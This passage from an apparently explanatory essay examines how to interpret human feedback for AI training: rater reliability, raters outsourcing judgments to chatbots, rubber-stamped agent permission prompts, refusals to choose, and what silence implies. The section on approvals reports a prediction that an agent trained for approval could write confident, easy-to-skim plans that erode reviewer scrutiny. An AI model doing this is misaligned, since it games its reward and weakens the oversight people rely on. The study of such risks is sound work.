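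Watching how one person's review times change may be more useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for reviewers who get faster while approving at the same rate, or who don't slow down when an agent's actions become more complex. Reviewers who have learned to recognise safe commands would also speed up, so the pattern is only a reason to look more closely. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving people who miss them a break or a different task. They warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behaviour to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows about the timer can wait before clicking.

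### Estimating each rater's reliability

When several raters judge the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979 for doctors' assessments of patients. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as correct and counts how often each rater agrees with it. It then calculates the probability that each verdict is right, giving more weight to more reliable raters, and uses those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's reliability. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates barely change.

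Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. They all agree on 44. Ana disagrees with the other two on 12, Ben on 14 and Carl on 30. Ana therefore agrees with the majority 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Carl 70%.

Consider a reply that only Ana calls unsafe, and assume that safe and unsafe replies are equally common and that each rater is equally accurate on both. The first estimates give these likelihoods:

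- If Ana is wrong and the others are right: 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072.
- If Ana is right and the others are wrong: 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037.

Ana now has a 34% chance of being right (0.037 divided by the total of 0.109), where the majority vote had simply counted her as wrong. Repeating the calculation for all 100 replies gives new estimates of reliability:

| Rater | Agreement with the majority | After one update | Once the estimates settle |
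|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Ben | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| Carl | 70% | 63% | 60% |

Majority voting made Carl look better than he was, because his own votes helped create the majorities. Under the final estimates, Ana is 60% likely to be right when she disagrees with both others. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can also identify a rater who calls everything safe.

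The method assumes that each item has a correct answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. Neither assumption suits matters of taste very well. Someone who likes brief replies in a group that prefers long ones will seem unreliable, however carefully they read. And if several raters make the same mistake, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

Tiredness could cause shared mistakes of this kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or fatigue may change what raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions may change in the same way. Suppose rested raters prefer a detailed reply 60% of the time and tired ones 40%. If half the judgments come from tired people, they will split evenly overall, however many the company collects. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal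 the cause.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and an audit plan, and have not yet shown that it happens. Public datasets often include timestamps but rarely record how long people had been working or what they had seen beforehand. A company with this information could show the same pairs to some raters early in a shift and to others late, and compare the results.

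### Raters who hand the question to an AI

A rater can now get a plausible judgment by pasting the question into a chatbot instead of thinking it through. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants on an online research platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. The share may be lower for simple comparisons, since clicking a button is less tempting to delegate than writing a paragraph, but many rating tasks also call for written reasons.

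Such answers can pass most of the checks above. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Hidden checks may be no harder for an AI. Liu and colleagues chose theirs from the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, its choices matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. A rater who consulted a similar model would probably pass.

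Reliability estimates could make the problem worse. If Ben and Carl both paste every reply into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they will always agree, and Dawid and Skene's method will give their answers more weight than Ana's. The reward model will then learn the chatbot's preferences from data labeled as human feedback.

People who supervise agents also delegate, often openly. In a survey of 115 software practitioners, 39% said they used another tool or agent to review an agent's work (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). This may catch more errors than a tired person would. But if the supervisor only passes on the second agent's verdict, the log records an AI's judgment as a person's.

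### What reviewers do with permission prompts

The dangerous command in Anthropic's August 2026 test was a known-answer question for reviewers, and only 13.6% of the paid testers caught it. The testers had signed up for a coding study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts, and fatigue is a likely reason. But each person saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through fifty prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

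Anthropic's customers approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This shows they are willing to say no, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a prompt does. Many people avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's commercial interest and the artificial setting are reasons for caution about these figures, but other research is consistent with them. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

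Their own study helps explain why people approve so readily. They interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and later ran a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care may well be lower.

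About 77% of respondents said they took more care when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Approval to delete a file may therefore deserve more weight than approval to read one, though Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands as well.

People can also approve a command quickly because they have carefully considered where it will run, rather than the command itself. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage. They had thought about the risk and decided the sandbox was safe. Their approval of a command there is weak evidence that they would want the agent to run it on their own computer.

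### How much an approval tells

Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, can be used to measure how much an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and reviewers approve 97% of the safe ones, or 9,603. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and at that rate reviewers would approve about 86 of the 100. The chance that a command is dangerous would then fall from 1% before review to 86 ÷ (86 + 9,603), or 0.89%, after approval.

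| Reviewer | Dangerous commands approved, out of 100 | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 1.00% |
| Catches 5%, like testers after fifty prompts | 95 | 0.98% |
| Catches 13.6%, like the average tester | 86 | 0.89% |
| Catches 90% | 10 | 0.10% |

The 1% and the 97% are assumptions, and experienced developers may catch more than paid testers did. But if a reviewer approves nearly everything, safe or dangerous, an approval hardly changes the odds that a command is dangerous. A rejection changes them more. The average tester would reject about 14 dangerous commands and 297 safe ones, so a rejected command has a 4.4% chance of being dangerous, over four times the original 1%.

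Repeated approvals are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Each approval by the average tester multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or 1.12. A system that treated fifty approvals of the same kind of command as independent evidence would multiply the odds by more than 300. But someone who has stopped reading would have approved all fifty anyway, so together they may be no stronger evidence than the first one alone. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

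The error can grow if developers train agents on these approvals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for approval could learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then examine its plans even less closely, and their approvals would become even weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues predict this from how such training works and do not report a case of it happening.

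## What does a refusal to choose say about a person's values?

Someone who reads two options carefully and refuses to pick either may reveal a good deal about what they want, while a reviewer who approves a command without reading it reveals almost nothing. The refusal can be a judgment about the question, because the person may find both options unacceptable or think that nobody should make the comparison.

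### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions about self-driving cars through an online game. Each screen showed two possible outcomes for a car that could not avoid killing someone. In one example, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Players judged 13 accidents per session by clicking the outcome they preferred, and the game had no button for treating the two groups alike.

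The researchers varied nine factors at once, including age, sex, social status and the number of people, and calculated how much each one changed a character's chance of survival. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Players also favoured women, though more weakly.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the forced-choice format had created some of these apparent preferences. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the US and UK into two groups. One group had to choose between two options, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat both equally. On that question, 87.7% of the first group chose to save the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most popular answer to seven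 of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people or fewer.

A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a gap of about two points in favour of saving women, although almost everyone rejects the distinction when they are allowed to. If two options differ in only one respect, even a preference that people would rather not act on can decide nearly every vote.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equal treatment, did not. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording on 843 people, saying that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, 92.6% still supported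 ignoring gender, but support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions.

The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 players who had agreed to explain their decisions after a session. They set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common choice for sex and fitness, but most players still favoured the young. Social status was the only factor where the slider settings clearly conflicted with choices in the game. Players had tended to save high-status characters, but they mostly chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues accept that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on that bias.

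Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it. But the pattern was the same among sliders that players had moved. The two sides therefore agree that most people don't want cars to consider sex or status. They still disagree about age, where the answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

Even a clear preference for equal treatment doesn't determine what a self-driving car should do if it is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by hitting a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 102 people a third option that specified an impartial rule: stay on course, choose at random or alternate. People chose the impartial rule in 90% of the gender dilemmas, 74% of those about status and 41% of those about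 age. They chose it more often when it meant staying on course (76%) than when it meant choosing at random (67%). A developer who interprets "treat them equally" as a request to choose at random may therefore be wrong.

Researchers still use the forced choices as a standard for AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely language models' choices match those of the original players on the nine factors. A model that ignored social status would score lower on this measure for lacking a bias that the players rejected on the sliders.

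### Refusing to name a price

Economists have studied refusals of this kind for decades. In *contingent valuation*, they ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a clean river. Some people object to the exercise and give a *protest response*, often by answering zero for something they value. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) cites a review of 157 studies in which protests averaged 18% of answers and reached as high as 59%.

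Economists usually separate protests from true zeros by asking why the person won't pay. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, asked households in New England whether they would give a stated sum each year to preserve wildlife such as the bald eagle. People who declined could say that the eagle was worth nothing to them, which is a true zero. Two other reasons counted as protests: that the money should come from taxes and licence fees, and that the eagle was important but the person refused to put a dollar value on it. Of 305 people, 207 bid zero, and 98 of those were protesting.

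Whether a refusal is a protest or an inability to judge is partly a matter of interpretation. Frey and Pirscher asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for eggs and meat from better-treated animals. They counted "too difficult" and "I need more information" as protests, although these seem closer to "cannot judge". They also asked people who had offered money to explain their answers. About 32% of the sample gave a protest reason, but only 9% both gave one and bid zero. A developer could therefore miss most objections by looking for them only among people who refuse to answer.

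Once economists have identified the protesters, they can drop them from the sample, count them as zeros or estimate what they would have paid. Suppose economists ask 100 people to value a lake. Sixty offer an average of $20, ten say it is worth nothing to them and thirty protest.

| Treatment of the 30 protesters | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $1,200 ÷ 70 | $17.14 |
| Count them as zeros | $1,200 ÷ 100 | $12.00 |
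| Estimate their value at $8 each | ($1,200 + $240) ÷ 100 | $14.40 |
| Estimate their value at $40 each | ($1,200 + $1,200) ÷ 100 | $24.00 |

Dropping protesters assumes they value the lake as much as everyone else on average. Counting them as zeros makes more sense if the question is whether people would accept a particular payment scheme, since protesters would reject it. Halstead and colleagues suggest reporting a range, counting protesters as zero for the lower end and as the average for the upper end. But as the last row shows, the true value will be above that range if people protest because they care unusually strongly.

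In the wildlife survey, dropping protesters raised the average bid from $9.80 to $14.46, but in one of the researchers' statistical models it lowered the estimated average from $20.43 to $15.77.

*Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data* (Collins and Rosenberger, 2007) used the third approach to estimate what people would donate to clean up a polluted river in West Virginia. It fitted two linked equations, one for whether a person would name a sum and one for how large the sum would be. The estimated average was $10 for protesters and $16.57 for the whole sample. In the same model, counting protesters as zeros would have lowered the overall average to about $15, and assigning them the sample's average would have raised it to about $19.

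The equations had a much larger effect on the estimates for people who did name a sum. Their estimated average fell from $98 to $24, although their stated donations averaged $126. Collins and Rosenberger think these people had exaggerated what they would give. That is plausible, but it means the result depends heavily on the model. *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses* warns that such models sometimes can't establish whether protesting is related to value, though it still prefers them to dropping protesters.

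### Trade-offs that people won't consider

Some protesters object to putting any price on what they value. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls trading something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money, a *taboo trade-off*. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars to save a boy's life. People condemned the administrator for keeping the money. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so quickly. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, long deliberation made the administrator look better.

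Some people seem to refuse to compare two things because they think it is wrong even to consider trading one for the other. Giving them more time won't help, and offering them more money for an answer could offend them more.

A refusal to name a price doesn't show that someone values a thing without limit. In the wildlife survey, people who refused to put a dollar value on the animals had given wildlife management an average of $27.58 the previous year. Protesters who objected to the method of payment had given $5.23, and everyone else $34.00. The people who refused on principle clearly cared about wildlife, but they kept most of their money for other things. The evidence is weak, since only about 36 people refused on principle, and when Halstead and colleagues asked how they would spend an imaginary $1,000 gift, they offered less than the other protesters.

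### Options that are neither better nor equal

Someone willing to compare two options may also find that neither is better and that they are not equal. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*. Joseph Raz defended this possibility in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and the usual argument for it relies on the *small-improvement test*.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a eulogy for her father and gets two drafts, one funny and one solemn. She can't say which is better. The chatbot then fixes a clumsy sentence in the funny draft, and she agrees that the change improves it. If the two original drafts were equally good, the improved funny draft should now be better than the solemn one, so if she still can't choose between them, the originals were not equally good.

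One objection is that, as the tie formulas assume, she might not notice small differences. Suppose she only notices gaps of more than one point, and the funny draft is worth 5 and the solemn one 5.8. If the funny draft improved by 1.2 points, she would notice the improvement, but the draft would be only 0.4 points ahead of the solemn one. She would then be undecided between the two drafts both before and after the improvement, which is consistent with ordinary scores.

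A second improvement of the same size is a stronger test, because it would put the funny draft 1.6 points ahead. In general, two noticeable improvements in a row must overcome any gap that was too small to notice. If she still can't choose, no single set of scores with that threshold can explain her answers.

She might also be unsure which draft is better, even though one of them is. Ruth Chang instead argues that such options are related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par", and John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in these cases. The test can't show which account is right, but "tie" is the wrong label on any of them.

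The wrong label also affects training. Suppose a developer records both of her undecided comparisons as ties, with half a vote for each draft, and records a win for the improved funny draft over the original. No set of scores fits all three records. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula puts the solemn draft 0.76 points above the original funny draft and 0.76 below the improved one. The reward model would then predict a 68% chance that she prefers the solemn draft to the original, and the same chance that she prefers the improved draft to the solemn one, although she expressed neither preference.

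### Finding out why someone refused

A refusal can therefore mean several things. The person may have a very strong preference, perhaps for an option that isn't offered. Their preferences may be incomplete, as with the eulogies. They may object to whoever is asking, or have an ordinary preference they would be uncomfortable stating.

The most useful follow-up to a refusal is the open question "What would have to change for you to answer?" People who refuse for different reasons should give different replies, and a developer can test each explanation by making the change the person describes.

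| Explanation | Possible reply | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong preference | "Let me choose to treat them equally" | Add the option, then see if they still choose it when it costs more |
| Incomplete preference | "Nothing, I just can't rank them" | Make two noticeable improvements to one option |
| Objection to the asker | "I'd tell a hospital, but not your company" | Have another organisation ask, or promise not to train on the answer |
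| Avoidance of discomfort | "I'd rather someone else decided" | Let them answer anonymously |

The tests matter because people may not give their real reason for refusing. Halstead and colleagues worried that some respondents had chosen a protest reason because it sounded better than the alternatives. For example, someone who doesn't want to admit to favouring the young may say that the question is immoral. A person may also have several reasons at once. The developer should let people decline the follow-up too, since someone pressed after refusing could answer only to end the conversation.

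### What one score cannot represent

A reward model that gives each option a single score can't represent incomparable options, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A developer could instead score each eulogy separately for warmth and dignity, and count one as better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The improved funny draft would then rank above the original, but neither would rank above or below the solemn one. The system would need another way to choose between unranked drafts, such as asking the woman what tone she wants.

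A single score can represent a strong preference, but not an absolute one. Suppose a rater believes that a chatbot should never reveal a patient's diagnosis, and the reward model gives −100 points for doing so. Training is designed to maximise average reward, so it would favour a change that made every reply 0.2 points more helpful but revealed a diagnosis once in a thousand replies. The disclosures would lower the average by only 0.1 points.

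If people refuse to choose between answers because they object to whoever is asking, their refusal shouldn't affect the answers' scores. For example, if people refuse to compare two answers about abortion because they distrust the company asking, giving both answers low scores would teach the model to avoid the subject, even though those people may have had no complaint about either answer.

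## What can a learner infer from silence?

When someone refuses to answer, a developer can ask what would have to change for them to answer. Someone who stays silent may never have seen the request, so a learner has to reason from probabilities. Silence is evidence that an action was good only if the person is more likely to stay silent about a good action than a bad one.

Suppose an agent announces each action in a channel where a reviewer can object, and 90% of its actions are acceptable. When the reviewer is watching, they object to 80% of bad actions and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 actions, a reviewer who watches them all lets 855 good ones and 20 bad ones pass without comment. The chance that an action was acceptable, given silence, is therefore 855 ÷ 875, or 97.7%. If the reviewer may be away, silence becomes common after both kinds of action and means less:

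| How often the reviewer is watching | Silent after a good action | Silent after a bad action | Chance the action was acceptable, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 20% | 97.7% |
| Half the time | 97.5% | 60% | 93.6% |
| A tenth of the time | 99.5% | 92% | 90.7% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Unlike silence, an objection is equally strong evidence however often the reviewer is watching, because a reviewer who is away never objects. Whether the reviewer watches often or rarely, 64% of the actions they object to are bad.

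Inattention has a similar effect to absence. If the reviewer watched every action but caught bad ones only as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, silence would raise the probability of an acceptable action to only 90.8%, about the same as for an attentive reviewer who is usually away.

A long run of silence can be weaker evidence about each action than a single silence. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to be at their desk all morning or away all morning. If they are there, they let any given action pass 87.5% of the time, so they would let twenty in a row pass only 7% of the time. If they are away, all twenty pass. After twenty silences, the chance that the reviewer is there drops from 50% to 6.5%, and the chance that a given one of those actions was acceptable is 90.5%. An agent that still assumed a 50% chance of being watched would put it at 93.6%.

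### Trainers with opposite habits

Some people, unlike the reviewer in this example, stay silent when they are displeased rather than content. Many dog trainers give a treat for the right behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built a learner that works out what its trainer's silence means.

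In their model, the trainer first decides whether an action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. The trainer then either reacts or does nothing. The probability of doing nothing is μ+ if they think the action was right and μ− if they think it was wrong. This gives the likelihood of silence in each case:

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

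Suppose ε is 5%, and a trainer who mostly gives rewards has a μ+ of 0.1 and a μ− of 0.9. This trainer stays silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner is choosing among four actions and has no idea which one is right, each starts with a 25% chance of being right. When the learner tries one and the trainer does nothing, that action's chance falls to 5%. With a trainer who mostly punishes mistakes, the two values of μ swap, and silence raises the chance to 67%. With a trainer who is equally likely to react to right and wrong actions, the chance stays at 25%.

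Loftin and colleagues studied people's training habits by asking them to train a cartoon dog online. As the dog learned to chase rats that appeared from the four sides of the screen, people could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Volunteers in two studies relied mainly on rewards in 125 of 227 sessions, used both rewards and punishments in 93, relied mainly on punishments in 6 and rarely reacted in 3. The researchers had recruited partly through dog-training groups, which probably made reward-only training more common. Paid workers training the same dog used both in 151 of 178 sessions, mainly rewards in 25 and mainly punishments in one.

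A learner that treated silence as approval would have misread nearly all the trainers who reacted to only one kind of action. People supervising a commercial agent may well behave differently, since most of its actions are acceptable and praising each one would be tedious. This is a guess that a developer would need to check.

The learner works out how a trainer uses silence from situations where explicit reactions have already made the right action fairly clear. If the trainer has usually said nothing after wrong actions in those situations, silence probably means "wrong" in others too. In the second volunteer study, this learner mastered the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence, though only 26 people completed a session. The advantage appeared late because the learner needs some explicit reactions before it can interpret silence. Both versions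 took about equally long to get three quarters of the task right.

A learner that assumes the wrong habit can do worse than one that ignores silence. With a simulated trainer who mostly gave rewards, a learner that knew the trainer's habit identified the goal in 65 steps on average, one that had to infer the habit took 69, and one that ignored silence took 153. A learner that assumed the trainer mostly punished mistakes failed in most runs, because it treated every unpunished mistake as a success.

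People's habits can also change partway through. One volunteer ignored the dog's mistakes throughout, but rewarded correct moves only at random once the dog had improved. Silence at first indicated a mistake, but later it often followed correct moves too. The model has no term for such a change.

The model allows for a trainer who looks away at random, because that raises both values of μ. If the trainer who mostly gives rewards misses half of the dog's moves, they stay silent after 57% of right actions and 93% of wrong ones. Silence is then only 1.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, down from about six times. Long absences are harder to represent, because the model treats each silence as independent of the last.

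### Replies that arrive late or stop

A learner also has to decide when a person has had enough time to respond. By the time someone reacts to a robot's movement, the robot may have made two more. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studies learners whose observer reacts late, reacts only some of the time and eventually leaves.

The observer was usually a program. It reacted immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The learner was not given these figures and treated all three delays as equally likely. It trained two predictors, one for the reward built into the task, such as one for reaching the end of a maze, and one for the observer's reactions. It combined them to choose its actions, and gradually gave the observer's reactions less weight.

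When the observer left after thirty attempts, a learner trained only on reactions stopped improving. A learner that combined reactions with a reward for reaching the end of the maze kept improving because it still received that reward. It trained its predictor of reactions only on the reactions it received, so it never had to interpret silence. But this solution depends on a second source of reward, and developers often ask for human judgment because they don't have one.

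Other methods do learn from silence and allow for slow reactions. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one in which a human expert can take over from an automated system. The method treats behaviour as good when the expert does not intervene. It treats behaviour as bad from shortly before the expert takes over, since they need time to react, until shortly before they hand back control.

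### Why a supervisor might not step in

More recent work on robots tries to model why a supervisor does nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people step in when they expect to do considerably better than the robot:

P(steps in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

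They give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose the supervisor expects taking over to be worth 2 points if the jar is glass and 0.5 if it is plastic. If taking over requires an effort of 1, the supervisor steps in 84% of the time for glass and 31% for plastic. If the controls are across the room and the effort is 3, those rates fall to 16% and under 1%. The supervisor's silence would then be poor evidence that they didn't mind the jar breaking.

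The formula uses the value the person *expects* from the robot, because they have to decide before they see its next movement. A supervisor who overestimates the robot's ability may therefore stay silent while it heads for the glass. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations are accurate, and list this assumption as a limitation of their method.

In a test with ten people who supervised a real robot fitting a block through a hole, the formula was better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds at predicting when they would step in. But these people had first watched the robot make three attempts, and supervising it was their only task. A developer who answers email while an agent runs may have much less idea of what the agent will do next.

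Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people may not judge a robot one action at a time. They recorded eight people supervising simulated robots over 24 training runs. The robot's chosen action was about as good, relative to the best one available, when people stepped in as when they didn't. People tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress or started to lose ground.

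Silence after one bad movement may show only that the supervisor is giving the robot time to recover. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model the chance that a supervisor steps in as depending on the robot's progress over a recent stretch. When they simulated supervisors with this model, six learning methods ranked in the same order as in tests with people. The evidence is limited because they tuned the model on human data and only four people took part in those tests.

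Supervisors of software agents may be patient in the same way. A programmer who sees an odd command might wait to see where it leads, especially if they can undo it. The agent would be wrong to conclude from the silence that the programmer would have approved the command if asked.

### What silence is chosen from

These robot studies treat silence as something a person chooses over intervening. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to many other kinds of behaviour. To interpret what someone did, a learner needs to know what options they had and what the robot would have done after each. It then assumes that people tend to choose options that lead to better results:

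P(choice) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options

Here r is the reward from what the robot would do, and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the opening section.

A person overseeing a robot with an off switch can press the switch, which stops the robot, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. If β is 1 and carrying on is 2 points better than stopping, the person does nothing 88% of the time. If carrying on is 2 points worse, they do nothing 12% of the time. Silence is therefore over seven times as likely when the robot's plan is good as when it is bad.

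An approval prompt reverses the meaning of silence, because the agent stays paused if nobody answers. By the same reasoning, someone who ignores the prompt has chosen to keep the agent waiting, so their silence counts against the action. The meaning of silence therefore depends on what the system does by default and whether the person knows this. Suppose a developer changes the timeout rule so that unanswered requests go ahead after ten minutes. If nobody tells the reviewers, they will ignore prompts for the same reasons as before, so their silence still won't mean consent.

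The options the person had are just as important. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can't observe an implicit set of options and may get it wrong. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* uses the term *choice set misspecification* for a mismatch between the options a person could have considered and those the robot assumes. A reviewer on a plane without internet access can only stay silent, whatever the agent does, so the learner can infer nothing from their silence.

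A reviewer in a meeting does have a choice, but responding means interrupting the meeting. If that interruption carries a 3-point penalty in the off-switch example, the reviewer does nothing 99% of the time when the robot's plan is good and 73% of the time when it is bad. Silence is then only 1.4 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, down from over seven times. Even this ratio assumes that the reviewer already knows the plan. If they would have to open a message to learn it, the plan's danger can't affect their decision to leave the message unopened.

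People often have several ways to respond. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct or instruct it, and they call this a *meta-choice*. A user who ignores a bad answer likewise didn't press the thumbs-down button, write in the text box or complain. Their silence is informative only if they knew about these options, and some of the users Sharma and colleagues interviewed did not. Metz and colleagues extend the framework so that feedback also depends on the person's condition, such as exhaustion, and on what the interface lets them do.

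### When silence is bad news

Economists have a well-known argument for interpreting silence harshly. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, a rational buyer should assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing.

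Suppose restaurants receive hygiene scores from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each score, and each can choose whether to display its score. If customers assume that a restaurant with no sign is average, a 3, then restaurants with a 4 or 5 will put up signs. The restaurants without signs now have scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 gain by displaying theirs. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the 2s put up signs too. Only the 1s have nothing to gain from a sign, so customers can correctly treat a missing sign as a 1.

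People don't reliably reason this way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a simple version of this game. One player saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. Players who saw high numbers usually revealed them, and those who saw low numbers often said nothing. Many guessers were not sceptical enough of silence and guessed too high, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses.

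The argument can apply to some requests in AI development. If a company asks its raters whether they used a chatbot to do their work, each rater knows the answer, can reply in a second and would like the company to believe they did not use one. A rater who leaves the question blank therefore deserves some suspicion, although the theory assumes that people cannot lie, and a rater could falsely answer "no".

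This reasoning does not apply when a busy person ignores a machine. The restaurant owner knows their score, but a reviewer who hasn't opened a request has no verdict to hide. The owner can also display the score with almost no effort, while the reviewer has to stop working and read. Such effort can stop the chain of reasoning early. Suppose restaurants would take the trouble to display a score only if it raised their customers' estimate by more than 1.75 points. Those scoring 5 would still put up signs at the first step, but those scoring 4 would not find it worthwhile at the next. A missing sign would then mean a score of 2.5 on average.

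The restaurant owner also cares what customers think, and puts up a sign because they expect customers to draw conclusions from a blank window. A reviewer usually has little interest in influencing what an agent infers about their preferences, and may not know that it infers anything. A user who hasn't been told that the system treats an unrated reply as a success, or as a failure, has no reason to correct it.

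## How far can missing feedback be corrected?

A developer can learn little from one user's silence, but with thousands of requests can try to estimate what the silent users thought as a group. In the chat service described earlier, 600 of 1,000 replies satisfied the user, while the log contains 30 good ratings, 80 bad ones and 890 blanks. Many satisfaction rates are consistent with those counts, so to recover the true rate of 60%, the developer needs either an assumption about the silent users or new data from them.

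### Bounds that need no assumption about silent users

The developer can start by calculating the lowest and highest possible satisfaction rates. If all 890 silent users were dissatisfied, only 30 of the 1,000 users were satisfied, or 3%. If all 890 were satisfied, 920 users were satisfied, or 92%. As long as the recorded ratings are accurate, the true rate is between 3% and 92%. The range is 89 points wide because 89% of users didn't respond, so asking more users won't narrow it unless a larger share of them respond.

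The economist Charles Manski set out this reasoning in 1989. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied it to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from that summer. About 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach took part. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. When Dominitz and Manski made no assumptions about the nonrespondents' views, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

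Even a loose assumption about the nonrespondents narrows the margin considerably. If between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If his support among them was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. All three calculations use the same poll data, so the added precision comes entirely from the assumptions.

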